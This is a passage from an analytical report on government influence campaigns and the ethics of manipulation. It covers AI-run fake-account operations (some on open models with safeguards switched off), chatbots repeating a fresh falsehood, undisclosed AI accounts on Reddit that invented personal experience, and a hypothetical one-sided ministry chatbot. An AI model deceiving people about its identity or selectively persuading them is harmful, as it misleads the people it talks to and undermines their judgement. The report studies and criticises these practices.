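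In some of Anthropic's cases the link to a government is much firmer. Three Iranian accounts belonged to people working in or for named state propaganda bodies. One of them said the job of cultural attachés was "not to be the narrator, but the director", and some of the material gave false claims the authority of Western research institutes. Anthropic linked another account with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates. Its user managed about 300 fake influencer accounts, copied the identity of a Swiss organisation for a front group, and wrote testimony for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council. The testimony did not mention the Emirates. Anthropic graded both cases Category Three.

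The Burke Institute, the supposed expert body in Israel that Russian operators promoted with ChatGPT, similarly borrowed its standing. Its website claimed UNICEF as a partner, which UNICEF denied. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of Category Three and that most of its posts had few views. The institute has disputed press coverage of OpenAI's findings.

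### Agents and chatbots as channels

In September 2026, the New York Times reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had built influence campaigns out of AI agents, programs that can operate software and complete tasks on their own (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026, *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*). Hundreds of agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts about politics and current events. People set up the systems, but agents handled every stage after that with little supervision.

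The Times, which relied on security researchers and anonymous US officials, called the campaigns crude. The campaigns matter partly because their operators used Chinese models that anyone can download, and in most cases had switched off the safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic can ban accounts on their own services, but they cannot cut off a model running on someone else's computer.

It is not clear that most operators have followed. *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, a report by the contractor Two Six Technologies, finds that the Russian and Chinese fake accounts it tracks on X halved their posts between 2024 and 2026. The number of accounts moved between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country without a major increase. The company concludes that the operators probably use AI to write better posts rather than more of them, and that few use agents to create accounts. Its figures cover only X and leave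 out Iran, so they don't contradict the Times, but they suggest that the agent campaigns were still exceptional.

Chatbots can also spread a falsehood without anyone directing them to. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people saw it within a day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Researchers, including some at Graphika, a network analysis company, linked it to Storm-1516, a Russian group known for videos of fake whistleblowers. The next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation to users, according to tests by NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods. AI Overview cited sources that did not mention the accusation.

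Jessica Brandt, who once ran the US government's centre on foreign malign influence, explains how chatbots can make false claims more credible in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. In the first hours after a false claim appears, there may be no reliable report about it, so a chatbot that searches the web finds mostly the claim itself. The chatbot then gives the claim to the user as an answer, which carries more authority than a stranger's post. Brandt thinks it is unclear whether Storm-1516 was aiming at chatbots or simply benefited from them. Drozdiak (2026) reported in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* that, in the weeks before the vote, officials were worried that rival states might try to shape chatbots' answers on purpose.

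The Talarico case, a failure on a single morning, is weak evidence about chatbots in general. Greene and Shapiro conclude in a preprint that chatbots seldom repeat Kremlin narratives. Their finding is compatible with the Talarico case, because a model can have a low error rate over thousands of well-reported subjects and still fail on a story that is a few hours old. Those few hours may be enough for a state trying to hurt a candidate just before a vote.

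### Companies for hire and the Malaysian case

Governments often hire companies for this work, which makes responsibility hard to prove. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that Vanderbilt University researchers obtained leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company that appears to have used generative AI to mine social media profiles and build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Anthropic found that a French advertising agency was behind some 70 invented news sites. Many of their articles supported the government of the Democratic Republic of Congo, but Anthropic found no evidence that any government directed the sites.

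The operation aimed at Malaysian voters is the hardest of these cases to interpret. Anthropic traced it to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company that sold access to its platform. The platform managed about a thousand fake X accounts and a fake news site called Malaysia Pulse. It combined census data with millions of voter records to target people in all 222 parliamentary constituencies on the issues of race, religion and royalty. Its operators also fabricated intelligence dossiers on an opposition politician and civil society groups.

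Anthropic's evidence does not show that a state was behind the operation. The strongest hint is a request for one million artificial views on the account of Malaysia's prime minister, but a supporter, a party worker or a salesman preparing a demonstration could have asked for that. The company also sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, but Anthropic found no sign that it got one. The operation reached Category Two.

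In November 2026 Malaysia's communications ministry told parliament that the regulator was asking Anthropic for more information, as Tjekdet's *AI-chatbot blev misbrugt til at sprede politisk propaganda* (2026) reports. The Istanbul company had tried to win that same regulator as a customer. This is a reason to want an independent inquiry as well, though it isn't evidence of wrongdoing by the regulator.

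Domestic campaigns can also be hard to attribute. In Kenya, one user had Claude write batches of 50 posts meant to look like spontaneous public opinion. Many praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and others claimed that the opposition was falling apart. Anthropic considered the ruling coalition a plausible beneficiary but could not say who had ordered the posts. The same user also used this process for shops. Anthropic found no real audience for the campaign and graded it Category One.

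### Democracies

Democracies, like authoritarian states, use covert persuasion abroad. Lawfare, a website on national security law, has traced a series of news sites that the US military sponsored for foreign readers. The early ones acknowledged their sponsor. Congress nominally ended the funding in 2014, but the sites seem to have continued under new names. Stanford researchers who studied them found both openly attributed and covert accounts.

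In June 2024 Reuters reported that the US military had run a secret campaign in the Philippines during the pandemic. Reuters identified at least 300 accounts on X that posed as Filipinos and disparaged China's Sinovac vaccine, along with Chinese masks and test kits. The campaign, the most notorious recent American case, did not use language models. It began in 2020, spread to other regions and ended in 2021. It aimed to damage China's standing, and it put at risk citizens of an allied country who needed a vaccine. It is unknown how many of them refused one because of the posts. The military used false neighbours to turn people against a good vaccine, the same method the invented ministry in the first section used to recommend one.

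Biddle (2025), in *U.S. Wants to "Suppress Dissenting Arguments" Using AI Propaganda*, describes a wish list of technology that US Special Operations Command hoped to buy within five to seven years. It includes systems of cooperating AI agents "to increase the scale of influence operations". The command argued that its own personnel could not keep up with the pace of the internet, and it wanted to influence foreign audiences in real time. The list does not prove that the military has bought or used such a system.

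A spokesperson replied that people would oversee the tools, and that the operations comply with US law and do not target Americans. The law and Pentagon policy generally forbid the military to aim propaganda at the US public, though posts on the open internet can still reach Americans. Those rules give foreign readers no equivalent protection. Human oversight addresses only the risk that software will act on its own, since a well-supervised agent can still hide whom it works for.

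Israel has also reportedly used AI to influence the public of an ally. OECD's *Israel Uses AI-Generated Messages in US Influence Campaign* describes a campaign to improve Israel's image that cost tens of millions of dollars, in which political consultants sent millions of Americans AI-generated text messages under fake identities. The details need caution because the entry is a machine-written summary of press coverage in the OECD's database of AI incidents, and the OECD does not present it as its own view. The fake identities matter most, because if the messages had named Israel as their sender, the campaign would have been ordinary foreign publicity on an unusually large scale.

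## The view that hiding the source makes it manipulation

One view holds that influence is manipulative when it is hidden, because people cannot weigh or resist influence they don't know about. On this view, the US military's covert posts about the Sinovac vaccine are manipulation in its clearest form. Filipinos who read the posts thought other Filipinos had written them, so they could not take into account the US rivalry with China.

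### Why hiding matters

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, give a full version of the theory. They imagine a manager at a car dealership who wants her sales team to work late. She can persuade them by arguing that long summer evenings bring in more customers or by offering overtime pay, or coerce them by threatening to sack anyone who goes home. Either way the staff know what she is doing, and even a worker who gives in to the threat can explain afterwards why he stayed. A manipulator instead interferes with how people make up their minds while they believe they are deciding for themselves.

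*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), a shorter paper by the same authors, defines influence as hidden when the target is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. Manipulation must also be intentional, so a cloudy day that puts someone off voting does not manipulate them.

Two stories about martinis show how much the theory depends on awareness. In one, a man who shouldn't drink has friends who parade martinis in front of him until he takes one. In the other, different friends know he worries about his weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where he will probably see them, and he stays sober. Susser and colleagues think only the second group manipulated him, even though he agrees that he shouldn't drink. He knew the first group was tempting him and could take that into account, but he didn't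 know about the second group's plan. Frederick the Great's guard on the potato fields is manipulation for the same reason, even if the Prussians ate better as a result.

On this account, the harm is to how a person decides, so a good result does not remove it. Susser and colleagues accept that a large enough benefit could outweigh the harm, for instance when someone's life is in immediate danger, but they expect such cases to be rare.

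Strictly speaking, influence counts as manipulation only if it succeeds, so a fake account that nobody reads has not manipulated anyone. It is also often impossible to find out how a message affected its readers. Susser and colleagues therefore call a practice manipulative if a reasonable person should expect it to result in manipulation. This lets them condemn the many covert operations that never found an audience.

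### What has to be visible

Sunstein, who helped coin the term "nudge", objects that "hidden" is too vague to define manipulation. He asks whether a government that puts graphic health warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues answer that people get by on reliable assumptions, and that smokers can guess roughly why the picture is there and how it is meant to affect them. If it turned out that alcohol companies had bribed officials to order the warnings so that smokers would take up drinking, the assumption would have been false and the public would rightly feel manipulated.

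This answer makes the theory much broader than a rule about naming the sender. Susser and colleagues say that Minnesota may have manipulated its taxpayers by telling them, truthfully, that 90 per cent of residents paid their tax, because the purpose of the message may have been hidden. They also count the political advertising of Cambridge Analytica, a British firm that claimed to target voters' "inner demons", since few voters would have known that an advert had been tailored to them. The source rule covers a government that hides that it is the speaker, while the hidden-influence theory also covers one that hides its purpose or method when people would ordinarily assume something else.

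### Could officials defend the method openly?

In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein borrow the publicity principle from the philosopher John Rawls. Under this principle, which officials can apply before a campaign begins, a government should not choose a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend publicly to its own citizens. They argue partly that such a policy will embarrass the government if it comes out, but mainly that a government that acts in ways it could not defend disrespects its citizens by treating them as tools.

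Immanuel Kant proposed a similar test in 1795. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains that he applied it to an action's maxim, the general principle behind it, and not to every detail. Police can therefore keep the date of a mafia raid secret, because they can publicly defend a policy of surprise raids. If a ministry announced, "When a vaccine matters enough, we will pose as your neighbours," the method would stop working, because people would begin to doubt every neighbour online, including the real ones. Reliance on secrecy alone doesn't condemn the ministry, since surprise raids also depend on secrecy about details. The ministry's policy is wrong because citizens have little reason to accept being deceived about who is talking to them, whereas they have good reason to accept a policy of surprising criminals.

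Kant meant the test only as a way to identify wrongs, so a policy can pass and still be unjust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if a maxim fails because announcing it would provoke resistance, then the less resistance a despot has to fear, the more of his maxims will pass. Chinese state media, for example, could report openly on the country's opinion analysts. The test also applies to policies rather than to the messages people receive. A minister might tell parliament that the vaccine chatbot favours vaccination, and defend this well, without most of its users hearing about it.

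Some philosophers reject the principle. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, held that an action can be right if done in secret even if it would be wrong done openly. A minister who agreed with him might use the false neighbours if they saved enough lives and nobody found out. This reasoning is weak because it depends on the scheme staying secret. The American campaign in the Philippines became public three years after it ended, and any lives saved have to be weighed against the loss of trust in health advice among people who learn of such a scheme. The minister would also be the only person checking whether the benefits outweighed the harm.

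### The American ban on covert propaganda

US law contains a version of the source rule. In almost every year since 1951, Congress has barred federal agencies from spending federal funds on "publicity or propaganda" that it has not authorised. The ban also covers contractors but applies only within the United States, so it would not have protected the Filipinos.

Congress has never defined the phrase, and a literal reading could stop an agency from publishing a leaflet. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress, interprets the ban as covering a few kinds of material, including self-praise, partisan messages and covert propaganda. Under the test in GAO's *Environmental Protection Agency--Application of Publicity or Propaganda and Anti-Lobbying Provisions* (2015), an agency engages in covert propaganda if it conceals from the target audience its own role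 in creating the material.

Whether a source counts as hidden depends on who the "target audience" is. In 1986 the Small Business Administration sent newspapers ready-made editorials. The editors knew who had written them but the readers did not, and GAO found a violation. It reached the same conclusion in 2004 about news reports that the federal Medicare agency had made for television stations to broadcast unaltered. In 2005 it ruled against the Department of Education for paying a commentator to praise a schools law, even though he sincerely supported it.

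None of these rulings depended on whether the message was true. Justice Department lawyers thought the Medicare ruling was wrong on this point, and that purely factual videos did not become covert propaganda just because viewers didn't know who had made them. Under their reading, fake neighbours might lawfully pass on facts about a vaccine as long as they did not urge anyone to have it.

### The Thunderclap decision

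In March 2014 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Army Corps of Engineers proposed a rule on which streams and wetlands the Clean Water Act protects. Many members of Congress wanted to block it. During the public comment period, the EPA set up a campaign on Thunderclap, a website that posted one message to many people's social media accounts at once.

The EPA wrote the message and needed 500 supporters before Thunderclap would post it. It got 980, and at 2 p.m. on 29 September 2014 the site posted the message on their accounts. The message began, "Clean water is important to me. I support EPA's efforts to protect it", and linked to the agency's page about the rule. Thunderclap estimated from the supporters' friends and followers that the message could have reached up to 1.8 million people, though many of them probably never saw it.

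The supporters knew who had written the message because the agency's name and logo were on the campaign page. GAO decided that this was not enough, because the message was meant for their friends and followers and the supporters were only "conduits", like the television stations. To the friends, it looked as if someone they knew was speaking up for clean water. The message strengthened that impression by using "I" and referring to the agency as an outsider would. Unlike a retweet, a Thunderclap post did not show where the words came from, and the link identified only the subject. Because the agency had spent money on something Congress had forbidden, GAO told it to work out the cost and report the violation.

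During the same dispute, the agency ran a campaign called #DitchtheMyth, which also gave people ready-made messages to post from their own accounts. GAO cleared it because the graphics carried the agency's logo and each prepared tweet ended with the agency's username, @EPAWater. GAO reviewed a third campaign, #CleanWaterRules, only for self-praise and cleared that too.

The agency never accepted the finding. According to Nextgov's *EPA broke the law with social media push, says GAO* (2015), a spokeswoman said that the agency disagreed, while Senator James Inhofe, who had asked for the investigation, accepted the decision and accused the agency of trying to "manufacture public support". In its formal reply, EPA (2016) argued that the supporters were not conduits, because they had to find the page, read about the campaign, look at a draft that they could rewrite completely except for the link,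 and then authorise the post. It also said it had not paid them.

This is a fair defence of the supporters, who acted by choice, but it doesn't address their followers, who could not tell whether a friend or a federal agency had chosen the words.

An older case gave the EPA a better argument. The Defense Department had given talking points, briefings and travel to retired officers who appeared in the media as military analysts. In 2009 GAO found no violation, because the department had not engaged them to deliver a set message. Viewers may have known as little about the department's role as the followers knew about the EPA's. If so, an agency can stay within the rule by handing out talking points instead of a script, which makes the test easier to get around than the Thunderclap decision suggests.

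One legal criticism faults the test for ignoring content. The office never checked whether the "truths" in #DitchtheMyth were true, so a false message could pass if the agency signed it, while an unsigned line about clean water failed. Thunderclap's format also encouraged first-person messages and left no room for usernames, so a strict rule might drive agencies away from useful channels. The suggested remedy is to weigh false or misleading content and extreme emotional appeals alongside concealment. Even that test would probably have caught the Thunderclap message, which didn't mention that a disputed rule was at stake. But it would also require an audit office to decide who was right about wetlands. The present test avoids this problem because people who disagree about a policy can still agree on whether the agency signed its name.

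### AI accounts and false identities

A US agency that used AI accounts to pose as ordinary Americans would fail this test more clearly than the EPA did, since no real person would have agreed to the posts. The case is harder if an agency tool writes a different post for each volunteer. An alert reader might have noticed 980 identical posts at 2 p.m., but a language model could write 980 different ones, mention each volunteer's children or home town, and spread them over two weeks. By GAO's reasoning, the agency would still be the hidden author. EPA's reasoning implies that volunteers made the posts their own by approving them. GAO investigates when members of Congress ask, so somebody would also have to notice the scheme.

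An experiment on Reddit, though not run by a government, gives some idea of what AI accounts can do with a false identity. Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers placed undisclosed AI accounts in r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the 1,532 comments that Reddit later allowed the forum's moderators to release.

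For each post, the researchers' system generated sixteen replies, had a language model choose the best one, and published it after a random delay. For some replies, other models first guessed the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. The researchers told the moderators only after the experiment had ended. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the project "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level".

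Jaidka and Ahmed found that the AI claimed an identity of its own in 42.9 per cent of the comments and appealed to first-hand experience in 64.7 per cent, but claimed formal qualifications in only 3.9 per cent. A language model labelled the comments, although the researchers checked a sample of the identity labels and found no systematic errors. Earlier research on the forum had found that most human replies made no claim to authority.

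The false identities let the software present invented personal experience as evidence. Readers can look up a cited study, but they have to take a commenter's word for a claim like "I work in tech". The AI had never held a job or lived through anything, so its personal testimony was worthless as evidence, and a label saying that a machine had written it would have made this obvious. Hiding the source therefore gave readers false evidence as well as removing a warning about the speaker. The accounts did win some "deltas", which users award when a reply changes their mind, but how much the false testimony persuaded people is unknown, because the released data don't show which comments came from which version of the experiment.

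People are entitled to consider a sender's interests and record when they judge its message. This counts against hiding the source even when doing so might persuade people to consider an accurate message. For example, a parent who distrusts the health ministry may reject a leaflet with its logo but consider the same facts in an unsigned one. Fake neighbours are worse than a missing name because they replace information about the sender with a friendly recommendation that no neighbour made.

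### Open pressure and partial disclosure

Suppose a health ministry sends a signed text message: "If your father dies of flu this winter, you will have to live with it." The sender is named and the aim is obvious, so the message passes the source rule, yet many people would call it manipulative. Philosophers have raised similar cases against the hidden-influence theory. Moti Gorin describes an employee who openly tries to get a recovering alcoholic colleague drinking again so that he can beat him to a promotion.

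Susser and colleagues reply that someone who sees such pressure and cannot resist it has been coerced, while someone who could have resisted has acted on bad reasons. Either way, the decision is their own. They also suspect that in most such cases the manipulator tried to hide the tactic and failed. That explanation doesn't fit Gorin's employee, who hides nothing. The reply also awkwardly implies that if the colleague could have resisted, the employee merely persuaded him, which the theory treats as the respectful form of influence.

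*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) makes the objection general by arguing that the hidden-influence criterion leaves out some important forms of manipulation and includes many harmless hidden influences. The criterion also implies that manipulation stops once someone reveals it, so a ministry could make any technique acceptable by announcing it. Defenders can reply that people may not understand a technique just because it has been announced. Susser and colleagues say that a bare notice does not neutralise manipulation, and that people would also need to know who is behind it and which strategies they are using. Few government messages could include that much explanation, and experiments are needed to test whether even short labels change people's reactions.

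Source, aim and AI disclosure also come apart in several of the cases so far.

| Case | Source | Aim | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| #DitchtheMyth tweets | Disclosed | Clear from the text | None known |
| Thunderclap message | Hidden | Partly clear, with no mention of the rule | None known |
| Reddit comments | Hidden | Clear, since the forum exists for changing minds | Hidden |
| Ministry's vaccine chatbot | Disclosed | Hidden | Disclosed |

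The American test covers only disclosure of the source, so an official account that a language model runs on its own would pass without telling readers that they were talking to a machine. The health ministry's chatbot is more troubling. People who see that it is an AI and that it belongs to the ministry may reasonably take it for an information service, so these two honest labels could make it harder to notice that its aim to persuade is undisclosed.

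Under the source rule, only one of the six versions of the vaccine campaign is manipulative, the one with AI accounts posing as neighbours. Under the hidden-influence theory, the signed messages that appeal to fear or family duty are manipulative too, because readers don't know that the ministry chose the emotion from a profile of them. So is the chatbot, since users would assume it was there to answer questions and not to raise uptake. The advert for everyone is acceptable under this theory, and almost certainly so is the same advert in areas of low uptake, where the purpose is easy to guess. The advert crediting the minister before an election is acceptable under both views, because any voter can see whose name is on it and what the date is.

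## The view that getting around people's reasoning makes it manipulation

Some people hold that a message is manipulative if it works by weakening or sidestepping someone's reasoning, even if the sender signs it and every word is true. Hidden influence is one way to do this, since people can't reason about an influence they haven't noticed, but open messages can do it too. When a ministry signs the text message about a father dying of flu, it hides nothing, so people who call the message manipulative must object to something else, often its effect on the reader's judgement.

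It is hard to say what getting around someone's reasoning involves. Taken literally, the phrase describes subliminal advertising, at least as people imagine it to work, but almost nothing that governments do, since guilt trips and exaggerations work through people's thoughts. If the phrase covers every influence except argument, then a graphic film about texting at the wheel, an appeal to the Golden Rule and a job applicant's smart suit all count as manipulation. Philosophers could treat feelings as part of reasoning, but then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, they still have to say which appeals to feeling are manipulative, which is close to the question they started with.

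### Three accounts of what goes wrong

Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, calls an attempt to influence people's choices manipulative to the extent that it fails to "sufficiently engage or appeal to" their ability to reflect and deliberate. The word "sufficiently" makes manipulation a matter of degree, and he says that without it the definition would cover a friend who describes an option in a cheerful voice. He uses a simplified distinction from psychology between fast, automatic thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2), and says that manipulators often target System 1. Sunstein (2025), in *Defining Manipulation*, now describes manipulation as influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice".

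One of Sunstein's examples shows how a true and signed message can fail this test. Officials warn people that their chance of dying of heart disease will triple unless they change a habit. The chance would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. The word "triple" alarms people who would not worry about those figures. Sunstein considers the warning mildly manipulative, but adds that it might still be justified if it saved enough lives across a large population.

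Robert Noggle argues in *Manipulative Actions* (1996) that beliefs, desires and emotions each have standards, and that a manipulator tries to make someone fall short of them. A belief falls short when it is false, attention when it settles on something that hardly matters to the decision, and an emotion when it doesn't suit the situation. The heart disease warning fails on the last two counts. Noggle's account leaves more room for emotion than most, because a lack of emotion can also be a fault, as when someone feels no fear in a burning house.

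This view has a weak point, which is that it's unclear whose standards count. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) describes Noggle's theory as influencer-centered because it judges an act by the standards of the person doing the influencing. Under that theory, an official who honestly overrates a danger and frightens people accordingly has made a mistake but hasn't manipulated anyone. Other philosophers ask whether the fear fits the actual danger. Each approach has a drawback when applied to governments. Using the official's standards makes the verdict depend on beliefs that outsiders can rarely check, while using the actual danger requires somebody to judge how large it is, perhaps in the middle of an emergency in which experts disagree.

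The pressure account treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, who wrote an influential book on informed consent, imagine a doctor who makes it clear that she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced but takes it to stay on good terms with her. She hasn't coerced him, because he could have refused, and she hasn't persuaded him either. The account explains what is wrong with nagging, guilt trips and emotional blackmail, which often involve no trick. It doesn't cover the heart disease warning, which puts no pressure on anyone, and most of its defenders claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation among others.

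In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, Noggle now tries to bring trickery and pressure together by defining manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. Trickery gives people a faulty belief or feeling, while pressure gets them to act against their own better judgement. The definition fits a smoker whose friends wear him down with offers of cigarettes. It fits less well when someone gives in to a nagging relative because they would rather have a quiet afternoon than keep arguing, which may be a sensible choice.

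The philosopher Shlomo Cohen doubts that any definition of manipulation will work. He also denies that manipulation is typically bad, since much ordinary tact consists of steering people around their insecurities. This is a fair point about social life, but a state has less need than a private person to spare people awkwardness, and far more power over them.

### Warnings, tax letters and defaults

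Pictures of diseased lungs on cigarette packets tell most smokers nothing new and work largely through disgust and fear. Sunstein accepts that such pictures aim at automatic thinking, but says there would be a good deal to say for them if they saved many lives that a plain statement of the facts could not. Noggle's *Manipulation, salience, and nudges* (2018) is more definite, concluding that nudges that make a fact more noticeable are manipulative only when they give it more prominence than its importance deserves. Smoking is so dangerous that a frightening picture is probably not manipulative by this test, though a genuine photograph of a very rare complication might be.

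Blumenthal-Barby (2012), in *Between Reason and Coercion*, would drop the word "manipulation" here and ask more specific questions. Does the influence block or burden any option? Do people know that someone is influencing them, and how? What would they think of it? What can they reasonably expect from whoever is influencing them? The cigarette packet does well on the first two questions, since the smoker can still smoke and can hardly miss the picture. Answers to the third will vary, because some smokers want help to stop and others resent being lectured.

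Letters like the British one telling people that most taxpayers pay on time are easier to defend. Sunstein thinks it would be a stretch to call them manipulative if they are true, because what other people do can be part of a reasoned decision, as when a taxpayer fairly thinks, "I will pay if everyone else does." Blumenthal-Barby shows that the same kind of message can work in different ways. Somebody who hears that 86 per cent of people wear seat belts may buckle up without thinking, in which case the message has bypassed her reasoning. But if her boss announces a day for wearing "I got my flu shot" stickers and she feels she has to get the shot, she is giving in to pressure she is fully aware of.

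The choice of statistic is a bigger problem for the letters. Suppose 90 per cent of people in a town pay on time, but only 55 per cent of the self-employed do. A tax office writing to a self-employed plumber could use either figure, and it will be tempted to use whichever brings in more money. Sunstein notes that the best way to change behaviour is to mention what most people do if most people behave well, and what most people approve of if they don't. Both messages can be true, but an office that always picks the more effective one is no longer trying to give the plumber an accurate picture.

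A default can influence people without any message. When a clinic books vaccination appointments in advance, many people keep theirs only because cancelling takes effort. Sunstein argues that this is not manipulation as long as officials hide nothing, because requiring people to book is also a default, and inertia would then keep many of them away. He adds that people opt out of defaults they dislike when doing so is easy.

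### The objection to nudges

In 2010 the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch published an influential objection to nudges. According to Gingerich (2015), they worried that nudges "may threaten the individual's control over her own choosing". They called nudges "prima facie as threatening to liberty, broadly understood, as is overt coercion" to the extent that nudges are attempts to undermine people's control over their own deliberation. Collins (2018), in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, quotes a passage in which they find something paternalistic in designing policies around people's "psychological foibles", even when the aim is to benefit those people.

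A nudge leaves every option open, but it can still be compared with coercion because it can be harder to contest. A person who has to pay a new tax knows about it and can complain, vote or pay under protest, while somebody who goes along with a default may never realise that there was a decision to argue about. The objection applies to nudges only so far as they undermine deliberation, which a reminder that a bill is due does not do.

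Defenders of nudges often reply that some framing is unavoidable. A surgeon can say that 90 per cent of patients survive an operation or that 10 per cent die, and patients are more likely to choose the operation if they hear the survival rate. Even a surgeon who gives both figures has to say one of them first. If every description pushes patients one way or the other, it seems odd to blame the surgeon for choosing a direction.

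Some influence on people's choices is unavoidable, but that doesn't justify every use of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a crowded subway train, where passengers can't help bumping into one another. Jones, on his way to a job interview, sees a rival for the job near the door and deliberately bumps him out just as it closes. He isn't excused just because some bumping is inevitable.

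The reply is also weaker than it looks because officials can often reduce an influence they can't remove. A surgeon who gives both figures leaves the patient much less exposed to either frame. A clinic can ask each patient to choose yes or no, and book no appointment unless the patient answers. An official who could easily have done this but chose the default instead needs another defence, such as evidence that most patients want the vaccine but forget to book.

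Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, replies instead that many of the mental shortcuts nudges rely on are good rules for reasoning, and that people can set them aside when they see a better way. Following the crowd to a restaurant is often sensible, and a person who knows that the crowd is a single coach party can ignore it. So people can reason well while being nudged. Parmer sees a new worry here, that designers can rely on people's good reasoning to lead them to the designers' own ends.

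Hausman later defended some paternalistic nudges. In *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (2022), he points out that anyone who claims to correct a flawed choice needs a standard of correctness. Thaler and Sunstein use the preferences people would have if their reasoning were free of flaws, but behavioural economists have found that people don't have a stable ranking of their options. The same difficulty affects Noggle's account when a government applies it, because the ministry that wants people to feel more afraid also decides how much fear is appropriate.

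### The advice to raise the sense of threat

On 22 March 2020, the day before the prime minister announced the first national lockdown, behavioural scientists advising the UK government listed ways to get more people to keep their distance from one another. They belonged to SPI-B, a group that reported to SAGE, the government's scientific committee for emergencies. Their paper for the government, *Options for increasing adherence to social distancing measures, 22 March 2020* (2020), said that many people "still do not feel sufficiently personally threatened", possibly because the death rate in their own demographic group was low. It advised that "the perceived level of personal threat needs to be increased" among people who were complacent, "using hard-hitting emotional messaging". To work, it said, such messages "must also empower people" by showing them what they could do about the danger.

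Critics of the lockdowns have since cited the passage as evidence that the state set out to frighten its citizens. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's copy of *Evaluation of options for increasing social distancing* (2023) added to that suspicion, because its marking told readers not to share it beyond the government and SAGE's participants. A confidential paper can still pass the publicity principle if officials are willing to defend the policy, and the government did later publish the advice. The paper also shows only what the advisers proposed, not what the government went on to broadcast.

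Following Noggle, we can ask whether the extra fear would have fitted the danger. For a man of 75 who still saw friends every day, it probably would have, because he was at serious risk and behaving as if he wasn't. A healthy 20-year-old was in an age group with a low death rate, so a campaign that made her feel personally threatened might have made her much more afraid than her own risk warranted. She still had a strong reason to stay at home, since she might infect older people. The advisers made that point separately, recommending messages that "emphasise and explain the duty to protect others". But nobody could be sure in March 2020 how dangerous the virus was, and some extra caution is reasonable when the size of a danger is unknown.

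In the same paper, the advisers also wanted guidance to explain its reasons and say exactly what people should do. This matters on Sunstein's account, because a frightened person with reasons and instructions still has something to think about. The pressure account applies better to another of their proposals, that the government consider using social disapproval against people who broke the rules. They warned strongly that this could lead to scapegoating. They also proposed tailoring messages, since some people respond to rules, some to duty and some to personal risk. The profiled vaccine messages apply the same idea to individuals.

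The advisers themselves wrote at the time, in a table assessing their options, that the side effects of raising the sense of threat "could be negative". They expected positive side effects from messages about responsibility and about the benefits of acting. They rated each of these options as highly effective only when combined with others. They also said that they had put the paper together quickly and that much of the evidence had not been peer reviewed.

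Their later statements put less weight on threat. Ten days after the paper, SPI-B's *Easing restrictions on activity and social distancing* (2020) reported that most people were already following the rules closely, which removed much of the reason to frighten them further. In May, nine behavioural scientists, several of them SPI-B members, published a commentary on how to keep people following the rules. According to Medical Xpress' *Be clear, positive, and targeted, to help public stick to social distancing* (2020), they called for clear, positive messages suited to people's age, culture and location, and warned that authoritarian, punitive or divisive messages would have the opposite effect.

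A critic could accept all these replies about what works and still ask whether a government may frighten people when fear is effective. Defenders can answer that many philosophers think manipulation always counts against an action but that a large enough benefit can outweigh it, and an epidemic is a plausible example. But they must also show that no less objectionable method would have worked, and the advisers had already listed alternatives with better expected side effects. Messages that raised people's fear to match a danger they were underrating are easier to defend, because they need no such justification.

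### The vaccine campaign and the one-sided chatbot

On this view, the signed advert in the vaccine campaign is acceptable whether it is shown to everyone or mainly to people in areas of low uptake, because it gives readers accurate facts to weigh. The minister's pre-election advert doesn't damage anyone's reasoning about the vaccine either. The false neighbours are manipulative because readers treat an invented recommendation as evidence. Supporters of the view disagree about the profiled messages, less over the technique than over whether each appeal fits its reader. Family duty is a good reason for a man who looks after his frail mother to get vaccinated, but fear is a bad one for a reader with little to fear. A ministry that picks whichever emotion will move the reader is no longer asking whether that emotion is a good reason. Whether the chatbot is manipulative depends on how it selects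 its facts.

Suppose the chatbot never says anything false, but mentions only what favours the vaccine. Sunstein gives commercial examples of the same technique, such as an airline that advertises a ticket at "just $199" when fees bring the total to $299. The airline's advertisement is easy to classify as manipulation because it leaves the buyer with a false belief about the price. The chatbot is a harder case because its users may end up believing, correctly, that the vaccine is safe and effective.

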